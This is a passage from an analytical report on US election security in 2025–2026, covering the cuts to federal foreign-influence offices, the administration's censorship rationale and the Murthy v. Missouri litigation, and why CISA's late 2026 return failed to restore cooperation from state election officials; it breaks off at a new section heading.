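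The government disputes part of this account. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the council's work, and an ODNI official said the number of assessments had stayed close to historical levels. One intelligence official said the CIA had resumed co-authoring some assessments in recent months. The account mostly concerns Iran and other threats, not influence operations, and it doesn't identify any missing election warning. But it shows that ODNI handed part of the center's work to a unit that was losing staff and CIA support at about the same time.

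### What Congress received

Three people, one of them a former US official, told Reuters that Gabbard's office had also stopped its election-threat briefings to Congress during 2025. Separately, lawmakers briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from her office after US military action against Iran in June 2025, and again after American forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking.

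Some briefings had resumed before she resigned in June 2026. Mastro and Cangialosi met congressional aides that spring, and ODNI described its briefings at the time as "on par" with those of earlier election years. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, did not attend but called the session "pretty unsatisfying". He asked The Record how a warning would now get from the intelligence agencies to local officials, given the cuts at CISA. Moving the center's analysts to new units did not address that problem.

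Jay Clayton became director in August and resumed congressional briefings on election threats. Warner and Representative Jim Himes both reported better access under him, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*. But Himes said that ODNI had not delivered the reports that the law requires 120, 60 and 30 days before an election, which were due in early July, early September and early October. NPR's *Top 2 Democrats on Intel say they're preparing for Trump to claim* (2026) reports that the two lawmakers received one classified report on October 20, two weeks before the vote. ODNI did not immediately respond to NPR's questions about the missing reports.

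### Whether the Election Security Group came back

The Election Security Group (ESG) ended without an announcement. On April 28, 2026, Senator Mazie Hirono asked General Joshua Rudd, the new head of the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, about foreign threats to the midterms. He answered, "I don't know that an ESG has been established yet," and added that they were prepared to set one up if required. He called doing so "really important" and promised to report back to her, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA chief warns foreign adversaries likely to target midterms*.

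This was later than in past elections. The two organizations set the group up early in 2022, and NSA (2022) publicized its work 75 days before that year's midterms. In *US cyber team hasn't been activated yet to protect midterm elections*, Lyngaas (2026) cites former Cyber Command officials who said the group would normally be staffed and briefing Congress by late April. Trump had also fired General Tim Haugh, who led both organizations and had run numerous operations against Russian meddling, in April 2025.

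Some of the underlying work continued. The National Security Agency had named an official to lead its election work, and Cyber Command told Lyngaas that it still acted against foreign hackers, including those trying to interfere in elections. Cyber Command also kept a voluntary program for exchanging information with more than a hundred companies. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, describes the program as a way to find and close security weaknesses. It is mainly about hacking, so it is not an obvious replacement for the FBI's tips about fake accounts.

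In May, The Record reported that the two organizations expected to bring the group back and would soon send proposals to Gabbard and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. On September 22, Hegseth ordered Cyber Command and the military's intelligence agencies to prioritize defending the midterms, and told Cyber Command to coordinate with Homeland Security, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Directs Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence to Defend 2026 Elections*. When the Pentagon published the order six days later, the group's role, if any, was still unclear, according to Mediafax's *Ordin fără precedent înaintea alegerilor din SUA*, a Romanian account based on American reporting. No one publicly confirmed before the vote that the group was active.

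That silence is only weak evidence that the group stayed dormant, because Cyber Command keeps most of this work secret. Weeks before the 2024 election, for example, it attacked the servers of at least two Russian companies that were publishing fake news stories aimed at voters in six swing states, but the public didn't learn of the attack until more than a year later. The Russians kept producing content through Election Day, though a source briefed on the operation told CNN that it had slowed them down.

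Timing is a better reason for doubt. Andrew Schoka, who worked at Cyber Command during the 2020 election cycle, said the group's operations take months to plan and have much of their effect well before Election Day. A team formed on the day Hegseth signed his order would have had six weeks before Election Day.

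## Why did the administration cut them, and how strong is its case?

Administration officials mainly argued that offices set up to counter foreign influence had become a way to censor what Americans said online. They also complained of duplicated work and misplaced priorities. No single document contains the whole argument, and the officials did not all give the same reasons.

### The reasons officials gave

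President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (Federal Register, 2025) on January 20, 2025. In it he accused the previous administration of pressuring social media companies to suppress speech it did not approve of. He barred federal employees from any effort to "unconstitutionally abridge" the speech of American citizens, barred the use of federal money for such efforts, and told the attorney general to investigate the government's conduct over the past four years. The order mostly forbids what the Constitution already forbade. It does not name any office that worked on foreign influence, and other officials decided which ones to cut.

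In a Justice Department memo, *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025), Attorney General Pam Bondi said she was closing the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and end the risk of "further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion." She did not mention censorship, and CyberScoop's *DOJ disbands foreign influence task force, limits scope of FARA prosecutions* (2025) notes that this part of the memo offers no further rationale. Prosecutorial discretion is the choice of whom to charge and with what, so her wording fits the memo's limits on foreign-agent prosecutions better than it fits warnings to platforms.

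Secretary of State Marco Rubio made the fullest case. In his statement closing the department's counter-disinformation office, he accused it of silencing Americans but gave no evidence, according to ASIS International (2025), an association of security professionals. He also said the office cost more than $50 million a year (Crozier, 2025). The same day, he published a much more specific article in The Federalist, a conservative news site (Rubio, 2025).

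ODNI called the Foreign Malign Influence Center redundant and claimed that the previous administration had used it and its predecessors to justify suppressing free speech. CISA gave the least explanation for its cuts. Kristi Noem told senators at her confirmation hearing that the agency had strayed far from its mission, partly by working on misinformation, but Homeland Security kept its review of CISA's election work private.

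Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Federal officials pressed platforms to remove lawful American speech.
2. Work against foreign influence gave them a channel for doing so.
3. Internal safeguards did not stop them.
4. The offices also duplicated other offices' work or strayed from their agencies' core missions.
5. The government should therefore close them.

### Pressure on the platforms

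The best evidence that officials pressed platforms concerns Covid-19, not elections. Justice Samuel Alito set it out in his dissent in the Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). In March 2021 Rob Flaherty, the White House director of digital strategy, sent Facebook an email with the subject line "You are hiding the ball." His colleague Andy Slavitt told the company that the White House was considering its options. In April, after Facebook explained that a Tucker Carlson video questioning a vaccine did not break its rules, Flaherty demanded to know why not and added that the last time "we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection."

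Alito argued that such messages frighten platforms more than they would a newspaper. Platforms depend on Section 230, a federal law that shields them from liability for what users post, and they are vulnerable to antitrust suits. White House officials had publicly raised the possibility of changing both Section 230 and antitrust law. Facebook promised to reduce the reach of posts that might discourage vaccination, although it acknowledged that users' stories about their experiences were often true.

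Nina Jankowicz, who had led a Homeland Security board on disinformation, told a House hearing that the "Censorship Industrial Complex" was a fiction (*Statement of Nina Jankowicz*, 2025). She may be right if the term means a single coordinated scheme, but the emails are real, and at least some of them read like threats.

But they are weak evidence against the offices the administration cut. The Court found nothing in the record to suggest that the FBI or CISA had dealt with platforms about the pandemic, and Alito confined his analysis to the White House and the Surgeon General's office.

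CISA's "switchboarding," in which it forwarded other people's reports of false election posts to platforms, is more relevant. The reports didn't have to involve foreign governments, so an agency that helped secure elections could be passing along complaints about ordinary Americans' posts. CISA usually told the companies that it would neither reward nor punish them for their decisions, but a company might still reasonably wonder why a federal agency was sending it the complaint. CISA stopped the practice more than two years before it put its election staff on leave.

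### The laptop story

In October 2020, about three weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published a story based on files from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. The FBI had been warning platforms that Russia might steal and leak documents before the vote, and some companies had responded by banning hacked material. Several platforms suppressed the Post's story because they believed it came from such an operation.

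The platforms were wrong, and the FBI had good reason to know the laptop was real because it had held the device since December 2019. The platforms had restricted a newspaper's report about a candidate's family just before an election, and the FBI's warnings had made that mistake more likely. The episode is probably the administration's best evidence that work against foreign influence can suppress American speech even when nobody makes a threat.

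The justices' account of the episode includes a general FBI warning but no request to take the story down. Much of the harm came from what the FBI withheld. It may have had legitimate reasons not to discuss evidence in an investigation, but telling the platforms what it knew might have corrected their mistake, while closing the channel between them would not have.

ODNI makes the more serious allegation that the center's predecessor, the office of the Election Threats Executive, coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on how to respond to the story shortly before Twitter removed it. If so, intelligence officials were discussing how companies should treat a particular American news report, which is much harder to defend than a general warning. But ODNI includes no messages or names in its fact sheet, and claims only that the relationship "may have been used" to turn intelligence against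 Americans.

Just Security replies that the center never recommended censoring specific sources, and that it exposed Russian operations as well as Iranian efforts to hurt Trump's candidacy. This is a good defense of the center, which opened in 2022, but it doesn't address the allegation about what its predecessor did in 2020.

ODNI also blames "the previous administration", but Trump was president in October 2020, so the example can't show that the Biden administration misused the office. It could support the worry that such offices act without much control from any president, but the current administration did not make that argument.

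### The account lists and the grants

Rubio's complaints about the State Department are more relevant to foreign influence, because its Global Engagement Center existed to counter foreign propaganda. He wrote that in 2020 the center accused thousands of accounts of spreading foreign propaganda, some merely for sharing articles or following certain accounts, and sent lists of them to social media companies for "review".

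If Rubio's description is accurate, the center treated what people read and shared as evidence of whom they worked for, so an American could end up on such a list without any contact with a foreign government. The center also tied public speculation that the coronavirus came from research in Wuhan to a Russian disinformation effort. Alito points out that the FBI and the Energy Department later judged a laboratory leak the more likely origin. Russia may well have promoted the idea, but Americans had their own reasons to take it seriously.

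Rubio doesn't say how many of the accounts belonged to Americans or how many the companies removed. He also objects that the center took part in the Election Integrity Partnership, a research group that flagged posts about the 2020 election to platforms, and that it "pretty much exclusively" singled out Trump's side. He gives no breakdown of the posts to support this.

The grants are a separate complaint, since they involved no request to a platform. One recipient was the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that published a list of the ten "riskiest" online news outlets in the United States. Rubio wrote that the list was meant to drive away the sites' advertisers and that all ten, including The Federalist, were on the political right. Another recipient, NewsGuard, rates news sites for reliability. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2025), which represented the plaintiffs in *Daily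 Wire v. State Department*, a suit over the grants, said its clients were still suffering from "blacklisting and demonetization".

Rubio did not show that federal money paid for the list of ten, and he gave neither the size nor the purpose of the grants. The objection still has some merit, because even a grant for work abroad supports an organization that is trying to cut off the income of American news sites. An office meant to counter foreign propaganda had little reason to take that risk. The natural remedy is to stop giving such grants, which have little bearing on whether the government should track Russian accounts.

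At the House hearing where Jankowicz testified, the subcommittee's chairman, Bill Huizenga, said his committee's investigation had led Congress to end the center (the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement* (2025)). The objections to the State Department's work therefore had support in Congress before Trump returned to office.

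### What the Supreme Court decided and how the case ended

Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users had sued over all of these contacts in 2022, in the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri*. On July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty ordered many federal agencies to stop encouraging platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court narrowed his order and dropped the State Department from it. But the court agreed that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had probably coerced platforms, and that CISA had "significantly encouraged" them without coercion.

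Judge Doughty accepted most of the censorship argument but still allowed these warnings. His 2023 order in *Missouri v. Biden*, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, let officials keep contacting platforms about foreign attempts to influence elections.

The Supreme Court threw out the injunction 6–3 on June 26, 2024. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to ask a federal court for the order. Because they wanted to prevent future harm, at least one plaintiff had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict that plaintiff's speech in response to a particular agency's actions.

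Only one plaintiff, Jim Hoft, who runs the website The Gateway Pundit, had posts that might have linked his complaint to the FBI or CISA. He pointed to a December 2020 post about Hunter Biden that Twitter had restricted. But Twitter had cited its rule against sharing private intimate images, and Hoft's brother had posted the material.

The Court also criticized the evidence behind the injunction, writing that many of Doughty's findings "appear to be clearly erroneous." For example, he had found that Twitter set up a streamlined process for White House "censorship requests," but the exchange he cited was about a fake account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter. The majority noted that platforms had begun restricting similar posts before officials contacted them, and that they sometimes refused to do what officials wanted. But it accepted that the government had played a role in at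 least some of the platforms' decisions.

In *Murthy*, the justices did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment, and they expressly declined to say where persuasion becomes coercion. Neither the administration nor its critics can therefore cite the case as a finding on whether the contacts were lawful or amounted to censorship. Alito thought the White House's conduct "blatantly unconstitutional", but only two other justices joined him.

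In November 2024, after the case returned to his court, Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to look for more evidence on standing. That search stopped in February 2025, and the government soon had little reason to fight the case. One plaintiff, Jay Bhattacharya, left the suit to run the National Institutes of Health, which was a defendant. Another, Martin Kulldorff, withdrew after taking a post in the health department.

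The two sides signed a settlement on March 23, 2026. Reason (2026) reported that it still needed Doughty's approval, which he gave, according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026). Its terms are narrower than some of the publicity suggested. Under the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*:

- For ten years, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA may not threaten social media companies with punishment to make them remove or demote protected speech. Nor may they unilaterally direct or veto the companies' moderation decisions.
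- The ban covers only the plaintiffs' own posts, and only on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube.
- The agencies may still give companies information that the companies are free to use as they wish, and may still call a post wrong.
- If an agency breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the court can only order it to withdraw the offending statements.

The ban does not bind the FBI, ODNI, the State Department or the White House.

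The Missouri Attorney General's Office announced that the decree "acknowledges" censorship by the Biden administration. But the passages the office quotes come from a description of the plaintiffs' allegations and from Trump's executive order. The parties also agreed that the settlement was not an admission about the truth of any allegation. Bondi nevertheless said in the Justice Department (2026) press release that the Biden administration had "coerced" the companies. No court tested that claim at trial, because the government had come to agree with the plaintiffs.

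### Whether safeguards failed

The administration's case is strong for the early years. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI dealt with platforms through the 2018, 2020 and 2022 elections without a specific policy for doing so.

The inspector general recommended that the department inform the public about its procedures and develop a broader strategy, but he did not recommend ending the work. Government Executive (2024) reported that he saw no apparent First Amendment problem in simply sharing information about foreign threats, although the way officials communicated it could create one.

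The rules adopted in 2024 required FBI staff to have "specific, credible, and articulable facts" tying an account's activity to a foreign actor before raising particular content with a company. Staff also had to make clear that they did not expect the company to act. A vague forecast that Russia might leak something, or a list of people who followed suspect accounts, would arguably have failed the first requirement.

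The conservative Daily Signal's *Is FBI Still Colluding With Big Tech to Interfere in Our Elections?* objects that these procedures lacked real oversight or transparency. It adds that the FBI insisted it already worked this way, which, if true, means the rules changed little. This is a reasonable complaint about an agency policing itself. FIRE, a free-speech group, takes a middle position. It argues that many government contacts with platforms are constitutional, but that agencies have to be open about them.

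Bondi closed the task force a year after the rules took effect. The administration can show that the rules came late, but it hasn't shown that they failed. Bondi's memo and the statements by Rubio and ODNI include no case in which the FBI broke them.

### Duplication and core missions

ODNI's claim of redundancy is partly plausible, since two of its other units also monitored foreign influence. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council disputed the claim, according to Arab News' *Trump slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million*. Having several offices work on the same problem is a reason to have someone combine what they know, which had been part of the center's job.

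Each closure also weakened the argument that the work was redundant. By the time ODNI made that argument, the center was, according to Just Security, the last federal body dedicated to tracking these operations. ODNI could still point to overlap with its own remaining units, but no longer with a dedicated team elsewhere.

The two complaints against the center are also hard to reconcile. Moving the monitoring of foreign influence to another unit would not end the abuse if the monitoring itself was abusive. If only the contacts with platforms were abusive, ODNI could have restricted them and kept the center.

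Bondi's point about priorities is harder to refute, because every attorney general has to choose among threats. But she included "hostile nation states" in her list of threats to the country, and NBC Connecticut (2025) noted that intelligence agencies had been warning about foreign influence for years. The task force was also small, so closing it freed few staff for immigration or drug cases.

### Closing the offices or limiting them

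Rubio was the only one of these officials to argue at any length that reform could not work. He thought the government's mistake in choosing people to police disinformation was "picking anybody to do this at all," rather than picking the wrong people. He wrote that citizens can sift information for themselves, and that a government that does it for them takes power away from them.

This is a serious objection to officials deciding which opinions are false. It is much less persuasive against attribution, because officials can tell voters who sent a message and leave it online. When federal agencies announced that Russians had made the fake Pennsylvania ballot video, they told voters something they could not have found out themselves. Rubio promised to fight "false narratives with true narratives", and naming the source of a fake is one way to do that.

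Private tips to companies carry more risk, because the public never sees them and they may lead companies to remove posts. Alito's point about the platforms' dependence on Washington applies here too, because a company might treat even a polite FBI tip as an order, though not every company did in 2020. A rule allowing officials to share only evidence about identified foreign accounts, and not to ask for removal, would prevent most of what went wrong in the laptop and account-list episodes. Analysts could still mistake an American for a foreign operative.

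The administration accepted a similar distinction in March 2026, when it signed a decree that bans threats but lets CISA share information. That makes it hard to argue that only closure would protect free speech.

The censorship argument doesn't apply to much of what CISA cut. Scanning a county's website for weaknesses, testing its defenses or warning the county about malicious software doesn't restrict what anyone can say. The argument is strongest against the State Department's grants and account lists, and against CISA's switchboarding, which had already ended.

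The remaining argument for closing the office is that limits on it might not last. The New Civil Liberties Alliance warned that a future administration could cancel Trump's order or get around Congress's funding cuts. But closure might not last either. By Rubio's own account, the Global Engagement Center had already come back once with the same employees. A later secretary of state could reopen the office as easily as Rubio closed it, unless Congress passed a law against it.

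## Why did the federal return to election security in 2026 not restore cooperation?

In July 2026 the administration began to rebuild some of what it had cut. Over the next three months it offered states new liaisons, a security plan, free services and a classified briefing. But few election offices seem to have worked as closely with federal agencies as they had in 2024. The offers came late, and CISA had lost many of the people who would have carried them out. Apart from these problems, officials withheld information that they could easily have sent, many of them because they no longer trusted the government with it.

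### From the July address to the August call

On July 16 President Trump gave a televised address about what he called grave threats to the election system. The White House posted declassified intelligence reports online as he spoke, according to AFP's *Trump advierte de amenazas a integridad del sistema electoral estadounidense* (2026). His niece Mary Trump, a critic, quotes him in *Donald’s Election Security Scheme* (2026) as saying that the evidence revealed "levels of hacking, exploitation, and foreign interference never thought possible" and that others had hidden it for years.

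The release included a CISA report on weaknesses in election systems. In a preliminary review of the documents, Free Speech For People (2026), an advocacy group, found no evidence that anyone had manipulated votes in 2020. But the group agreed that election systems are poorly secured, and noted that CISA had drawn mainly on information from the Biden years. Trump therefore had a point about the weaknesses, but his administration had spent 18 months shrinking CISA, which helped states fix them.

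The next day, officials emailed congressional staff a summary of CISA's return to election work, which Sneed and colleagues obtained. CISA would move some of its remaining staff into liaison posts to "build trusted relationships" with state and local officials. It needed to do this partly because it had forced out the advisers who already had those relationships. It would also reuse a security arrangement from that summer's soccer World Cup and, within 30 days, publish a plan describing the available help.

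Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised the plan by mid-August. In the same announcement, he threatened election officials who did not go along with the administration's methods of looking for noncitizen voters, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *40 days to midterms, election officials say new U.S. cyber plan comes too late*. Research shows that noncitizens very rarely vote.

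Mullin and Trump also accused the government of covering up Iran's operation against voters in 2020. Mullin left out that the first Trump administration had announced the operation publicly, with CISA's director, Chris Krebs, standing next to the Director of National Intelligence. CISA had also helped explain the Iranian threat to election officials at the time, so many of the people Mullin wanted to win back had reason to know the accusation was wrong.

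In August CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, and an assistant director, Jim Harrell, joined a call with secretaries of state from both parties. The secretaries hoped to hear about classified briefings, equipment testing or training, but participants told Votebeat (*I don't trust you*, 2026) that they got a generic briefing and that the two men seemed more interested in the 2028 election. Adrian Fontes, Arizona's secretary of state, told them he did not trust them because their boss had threatened to criminalize his work. Fontes said the officials acknowledged it was too late for them to do anything for 2026.

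Other people on the call were less hostile. Steve Hobbs of Washington called it a "positive step" but said officials needed steady support, not attention only when a major election was near. Steve Simon of Minnesota told the Associated Press that he appreciated CISA's interest in rebuilding relationships, though states had already found other partners. Fontes, Hobbs and Simon are all Democrats, so party doesn't explain their different reactions.

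### What CISA offered in its September plan

CISA published its 13-page Election Infrastructure Security Plan on September 24, more than five weeks after Mullin's deadline and 40 days before the vote. Michigan had already sent out mail ballots.

According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), CISA warned that attackers can often reach election systems through an office's ordinary computer network, and that many offices struggle with basic security. The agency said attackers had tried to break into voter registration databases in all 50 states and had succeeded in at least 20 over the past decade. It also warned about temporary workers, whom offices may vet less thoroughly than permanent staff, and about physical dangers such as bomb threats.

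CISA advised officials to use paper ballots and check them by hand after the election, require a second proof of identity at login, monitor their networks, and have ballots handled by pairs of workers from different parties. It also listed free services:

- penetration tests and scans for weaknesses;
- ready-made packages for tabletop exercises;
- workshops and briefings on particular subjects;
- a catalog of software flaws that attackers are known to be using;
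- contact with regional security advisers.

Most of this is sound advice, and election officials already followed much of it, but some of it was impossible to act on in 40 days. For example, CISA urged officials and vendors to change certification rules so that installing security updates would not affect a voting system's certification, but the federal commission that certifies voting systems had lost its last member in July.

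The Los Angeles Times reports that CISA mentioned no specific threats for 2026 from Russia, Iran or China. Infosecurity Magazine likewise describes threats sorted by method, with no country named. Its figure for database break-ins refers to "threat actors", a term that covers criminals as well as foreign governments.

This omission probably did little harm to computer security. An office can tighten its logins without knowing which country might attack it, and officials in five states had told the Justice Department's inspector general in 2024 that attribution was not critical to their response. CISA also had good reason to keep intelligence out of a public document.

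The omission matters more for influence operations, where exposing the foreign source is the government's main lawful remedy. CISA seems to have written the plan with little thought of influence operations. The department's announcement, which Tulsa Today (2026) reproduced, describes threats to election "technologies, processes, facilities, and personnel". If a fake video of its ballots appeared, a county that had followed all of CISA's advice would have better audits to cite but would be no more likely to find out who made it.

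The plan does not specifically mention the EI-ISAC, the information-sharing hub that CISA had stopped funding, according to Infosecurity Magazine. CISA instead pointed officials to fusion centers, where police and other agencies exchange information about threats. Heather Honey, Homeland Security's deputy assistant secretary for election integrity, had already pointed state officials to fusion centers in September 2025, when she said that the discontinued information centers would not return. Her proposal raised doubts about whether fusion centers had the time or expertise for elections, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s ‘Election Integrity’ Chief Freaks Out Officials*, which relays a New York Times report.

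Congress had meanwhile directed money to the EI-ISAC. In early September, Padilla and Morelle (2026), the senior Democrats on the two congressional committees that oversee elections, complained that the administration had still not restored the funding. The administration was therefore building new channels while withholding money from one that many election offices still used.

CISA also wrote that Homeland Security had "consistently supported" its services to election officials. This is false for the election program, which CISA paused in early 2025, as House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) point out. Several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that they could not get penetration tests or live exercises before the midterms.

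The claim that help never stopped is closer to the truth for general cybersecurity services. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, said CISA had kept checking his office's public websites for free. But the document was meant to win back officials who had gone without help, and telling them it had never stopped was a poor way to do that.

### The online platform and the October briefing

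CISA's plan did not replace the fast, two-way contact that election offices used to have. In the previous four federal elections, CISA had run a coordination center on Election Day that relayed threat warnings and received reports from the field. In the last weeks before the midterms, Homeland Security hurried to set up an online platform for sharing intelligence. Election officials were widely skeptical of it, according to HeadTopics' *Debilidad en canales de inteligencia electoral de EE.UU*, a Spanish-language summary of CNN's reporting.

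Federal officials had also arranged a classified briefing for election officials in mid-October, but the video link failed and they had to reschedule. The problem was small and the later session went smoothly, but by then voting was already under way in many places.

Ryan Macias, the former CISA consultant, told CNN that local officials often did not know whom to contact when something went wrong. CISA had removed the regional advisers they would once have called, and a website launched in October could hardly replace them.

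David Becker, an election expert and former Justice Department lawyer, said he knew of no election official in either party who was actively sharing cybersecurity information with the federal government. Arizona planned to accept federal help on Election Day, but an office can do that without handing over anything sensitive.

### Why states held back

In late January 2026, FBI agents with a search warrant took 2020 ballots from the elections office in Fulton County, Georgia. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, was present. She cited her responsibility for foreign threats but gave no public evidence of any foreign connection to the county.

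A week later, an FBI official sent state election chiefs a standard invitation to discuss midterm security. Lyngaas and Perez (2026) reported in *States’ mistrust of Trump’s fraud crusade could hinder fight against foreign influence* that some federal officials worried states would now distrust even routine contact. A Republican election official spoke of an "erosion of trust". Others in the field warned against raising alarm over an ordinary email when there were better reasons for concern.

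The meeting gave states another reason to be cautious. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon Secretary of State Read ‘deeply concerned’ about election conspiracies* (2026), Honey used the meeting to urge states to check their voter lists against SAVE, a Homeland Security database of citizenship and immigration status. Twenty-three states already used SAVE for voter registration or to maintain their voter lists. Oregon did not, because the database had repeatedly flagged US citizens as possible noncitizens. According to Oregon's summary of the call, Honey mostly avoided questions from four Democratic secretaries of state about the data states provide to SAVE.

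By then the federal government had sued Oregon and 28 other states for access to their voter rolls. States fighting these lawsuits had an obvious reason not to show another federal agency the security weaknesses in their voter databases.

Federal pressure on states grew during the summer. *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) reported in July that state officials were taking legal precautions after a Justice Department warning about voter rolls. They feared they could be criminally investigated for ignoring federal directives they distrusted. Votebeat reports that the federal government was threatening to arrest officials who let noncitizens vote. Mullin also vowed to withhold federal money from states that did not adopt the administration's election changes.

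The administration has a legitimate interest in enforcing the rule that only citizens may vote in federal elections, but one department can't easily enforce that rule and also offer election officials voluntary help. An official who thinks Homeland Security may be building a case against her is unlikely to invite its staff to look for mistakes in her systems.

The administration's release of records did more direct damage. ProPublica reports that, while reviving debunked theories about the 2020 election, the administration declassified files containing sensitive material that state officials had given CISA in confidence. Laws that kept outsiders from demanding such records gave states little reassurance if the federal government itself chose to publish them.

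A former senior federal cybersecurity official who now advises states told ProPublica that the administration had violated "the entire premise" of the relationship, and doubted that states would share information with CISA again. This loss of trust was probably the hardest damage to repair. CISA can hire new advisers, but it can't take back a published record, and its liaisons can't promise that the White House won't release another.

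ProPublica also found that, early in Trump's second term, political appointees at Homeland Security had asked CISA to acquire a voting machine secretly, hack it and report the results for the White House. They told CISA not to alert the manufacturer to any flaws. CISA's staff said they couldn't do it, partly because the administration had just laid off the people with the necessary skills, and the appointees eventually gave up. The story appeared on October 19, too late to explain why states had been holding back for months, but it closely matched what some of them feared.

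Officials also knew how the people asking for their trust had responded to the 2020 election. Mullin, as a member of Congress, had voted against certifying the presidential result, and Honey had falsely claimed that Pennsylvania counted more ballots than it had voters. Many local officials across the political spectrum told NPR they were avoiding sharing voter data or security information with the federal government. Matt Crane, a former Republican county clerk who runs Colorado's association of clerks, said he was "actively discouraging" such sharing.

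### Why free services were not enough

CISA could not require any election office to use its services, so each office had to decide whether the help was worth the risk. Reading a public advisory or downloading an exercise package reveals nothing about an office, so even a distrustful official can do both.

A penetration test is riskier for an election office than services that reveal less, because it produces a list of ways to break in. Before 2025 the main danger was a leak. In 2026, officials also had to consider that the administration might publish the list, present it as proof that the state's results were unreliable or use it in an investigation. Although the test was still free, these added risks meant that distrust did the most harm to the services that could reveal the most about an office's weaknesses.

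NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* quotes Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, calling CISA "another set of eyes" that could see further than his state's agencies. CISA had that wider view partly because states reported activity on their networks. With fewer reports, its warnings would become less useful, and election offices would have even less reason to cooperate.

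Election officials can receive a federal warning without giving up any information, but a warning or attribution works only if they and the public believe that whoever issued it is telling the truth. By late October, leading Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees were preparing for the possibility that Trump would allege foreign interference to discredit unfavorable results, according to News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they're wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026). Election officials with the same worry might hesitate to trust a sudden announcement about a foreign operation, even an accurate one.

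Some states had begun planning for possible interference by the federal government itself. Simon told CNN that this was a new hazard on Minnesota's list, according to Scripps News' *How officials are preparing for Election Day disruptions* (2026). Early in-person voting went ahead without reports of major disruptions involving the federal government, so the worst of these fears had not come true by the final days of the campaign. But federal officials were still sending states demands about particular ballots. They told election officials in Washington, where Secretary of State Hobbs had described the August call as a positive step, to set aside the ballots of 400 alleged noncitizens, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Federal Interference but Expect to Persevere*.

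### The administration's answer

Mullin said CISA had "returned to its core mission" of protecting critical infrastructure and Homeland Security would carry out the September plan in full. Andersen described the free services as further support for states. In a statement to ProPublica, White House spokesperson Lauren Bis said Trump had done more than any other president to ensure free and fair elections. She referred specific questions about CISA's election work to Homeland Security, which did not answer them.

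Supporters also stressed that the plan was optional. RedState's *Trump Admin Releases a Comprehensive Cybersecurity Plan on Safeguarding the Midterms* (2026) calls it "guidance, not a mandate" and says that state and local partners had requested and welcomed it. That is a fair answer to anyone who saw the plan as a federal takeover of elections, but it doesn't tell officials what will happen to their test results.

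Some Republican election officials thought critics exaggerated the problem. Warner of West Virginia regarded CISA as "a resource and not as a service provider". His office had hired one of CISA's departing election advisers, and he said he could phone other secretaries of state when he needed them. Paul Pate of Iowa told Sneed and colleagues that his state had learned how to run tabletop exercises from its federal partners and then taught others to run them.

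Their accounts are good evidence that a well-prepared state could manage without much federal help in 2026. But states had also gained a lot from CISA's earlier work. Iowa learned its exercises from the agency, and West Virginia hired the agency's adviser. State and local officials were confident in their own defenses but acknowledged that they could not combine intelligence from many agencies as the federal government could.

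Cooperation did improve between the intelligence agencies and Congress. DiMolfetta reported that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes described better access under Jay Clayton. Their account is more credible because both are Democrats with little reason to flatter the administration. A new director could repair that relationship fairly quickly because lawmakers did not have to give him anything sensitive in return. But their better access did little for county clerks, since members of Congress can't pass classified warnings on to election offices.

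### How weak the channels were on November 1

Two days before the vote, CNN reported that the channels for telling election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since the 2016 election. The finding, quoted by Political Wire, rests on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts. They said the agencies were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts to influence voters, but the cuts had made it harder to relay the intelligence.

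Macias's account is expert judgment, not a measurement. It isn't fully independent of the other reporting, since he spoke to both CNN and ProPublica, and he had worked with CISA on the system whose loss he described. But his account fits what state officials said about missing services and what a CISA official told congressional staff in July about the agency's lack of people.

Election security in 2026 could be the "weakest since 2016" and still be stronger than it was in 2016. CISA did not exist then, and Homeland Security had not yet designated elections as critical infrastructure. In 2026 many officials had years of training and could still get alerts from the EI-ISAC if someone paid for their membership.

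On Election Day, CISA canceled its press briefing, though it had held such calls with reporters in every presidential and midterm election since 2017. Excélsior's *Agencia de seguridad electoral de EU no ofrecerá ruedas de prensa hoy* (2026) reports that an agency spokesperson told NBC News that CISA had the specialists and tools to respond to cyber threats and was stronger than ever. The cancellation meant reporters lost a regular chance to ask the agency about any rumors of foreign activity that day.

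## What did states and technology companies do without federal help?

During 2025 and 2026, most states responded to the loss of CISA's help by hiring private companies, relying on other state agencies and paying for memberships that used to be free. Technology companies kept looking for foreign operations on their own services, and the big AI companies assigned more staff to this work than they had in 2024.

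### Tests, exercises and advice

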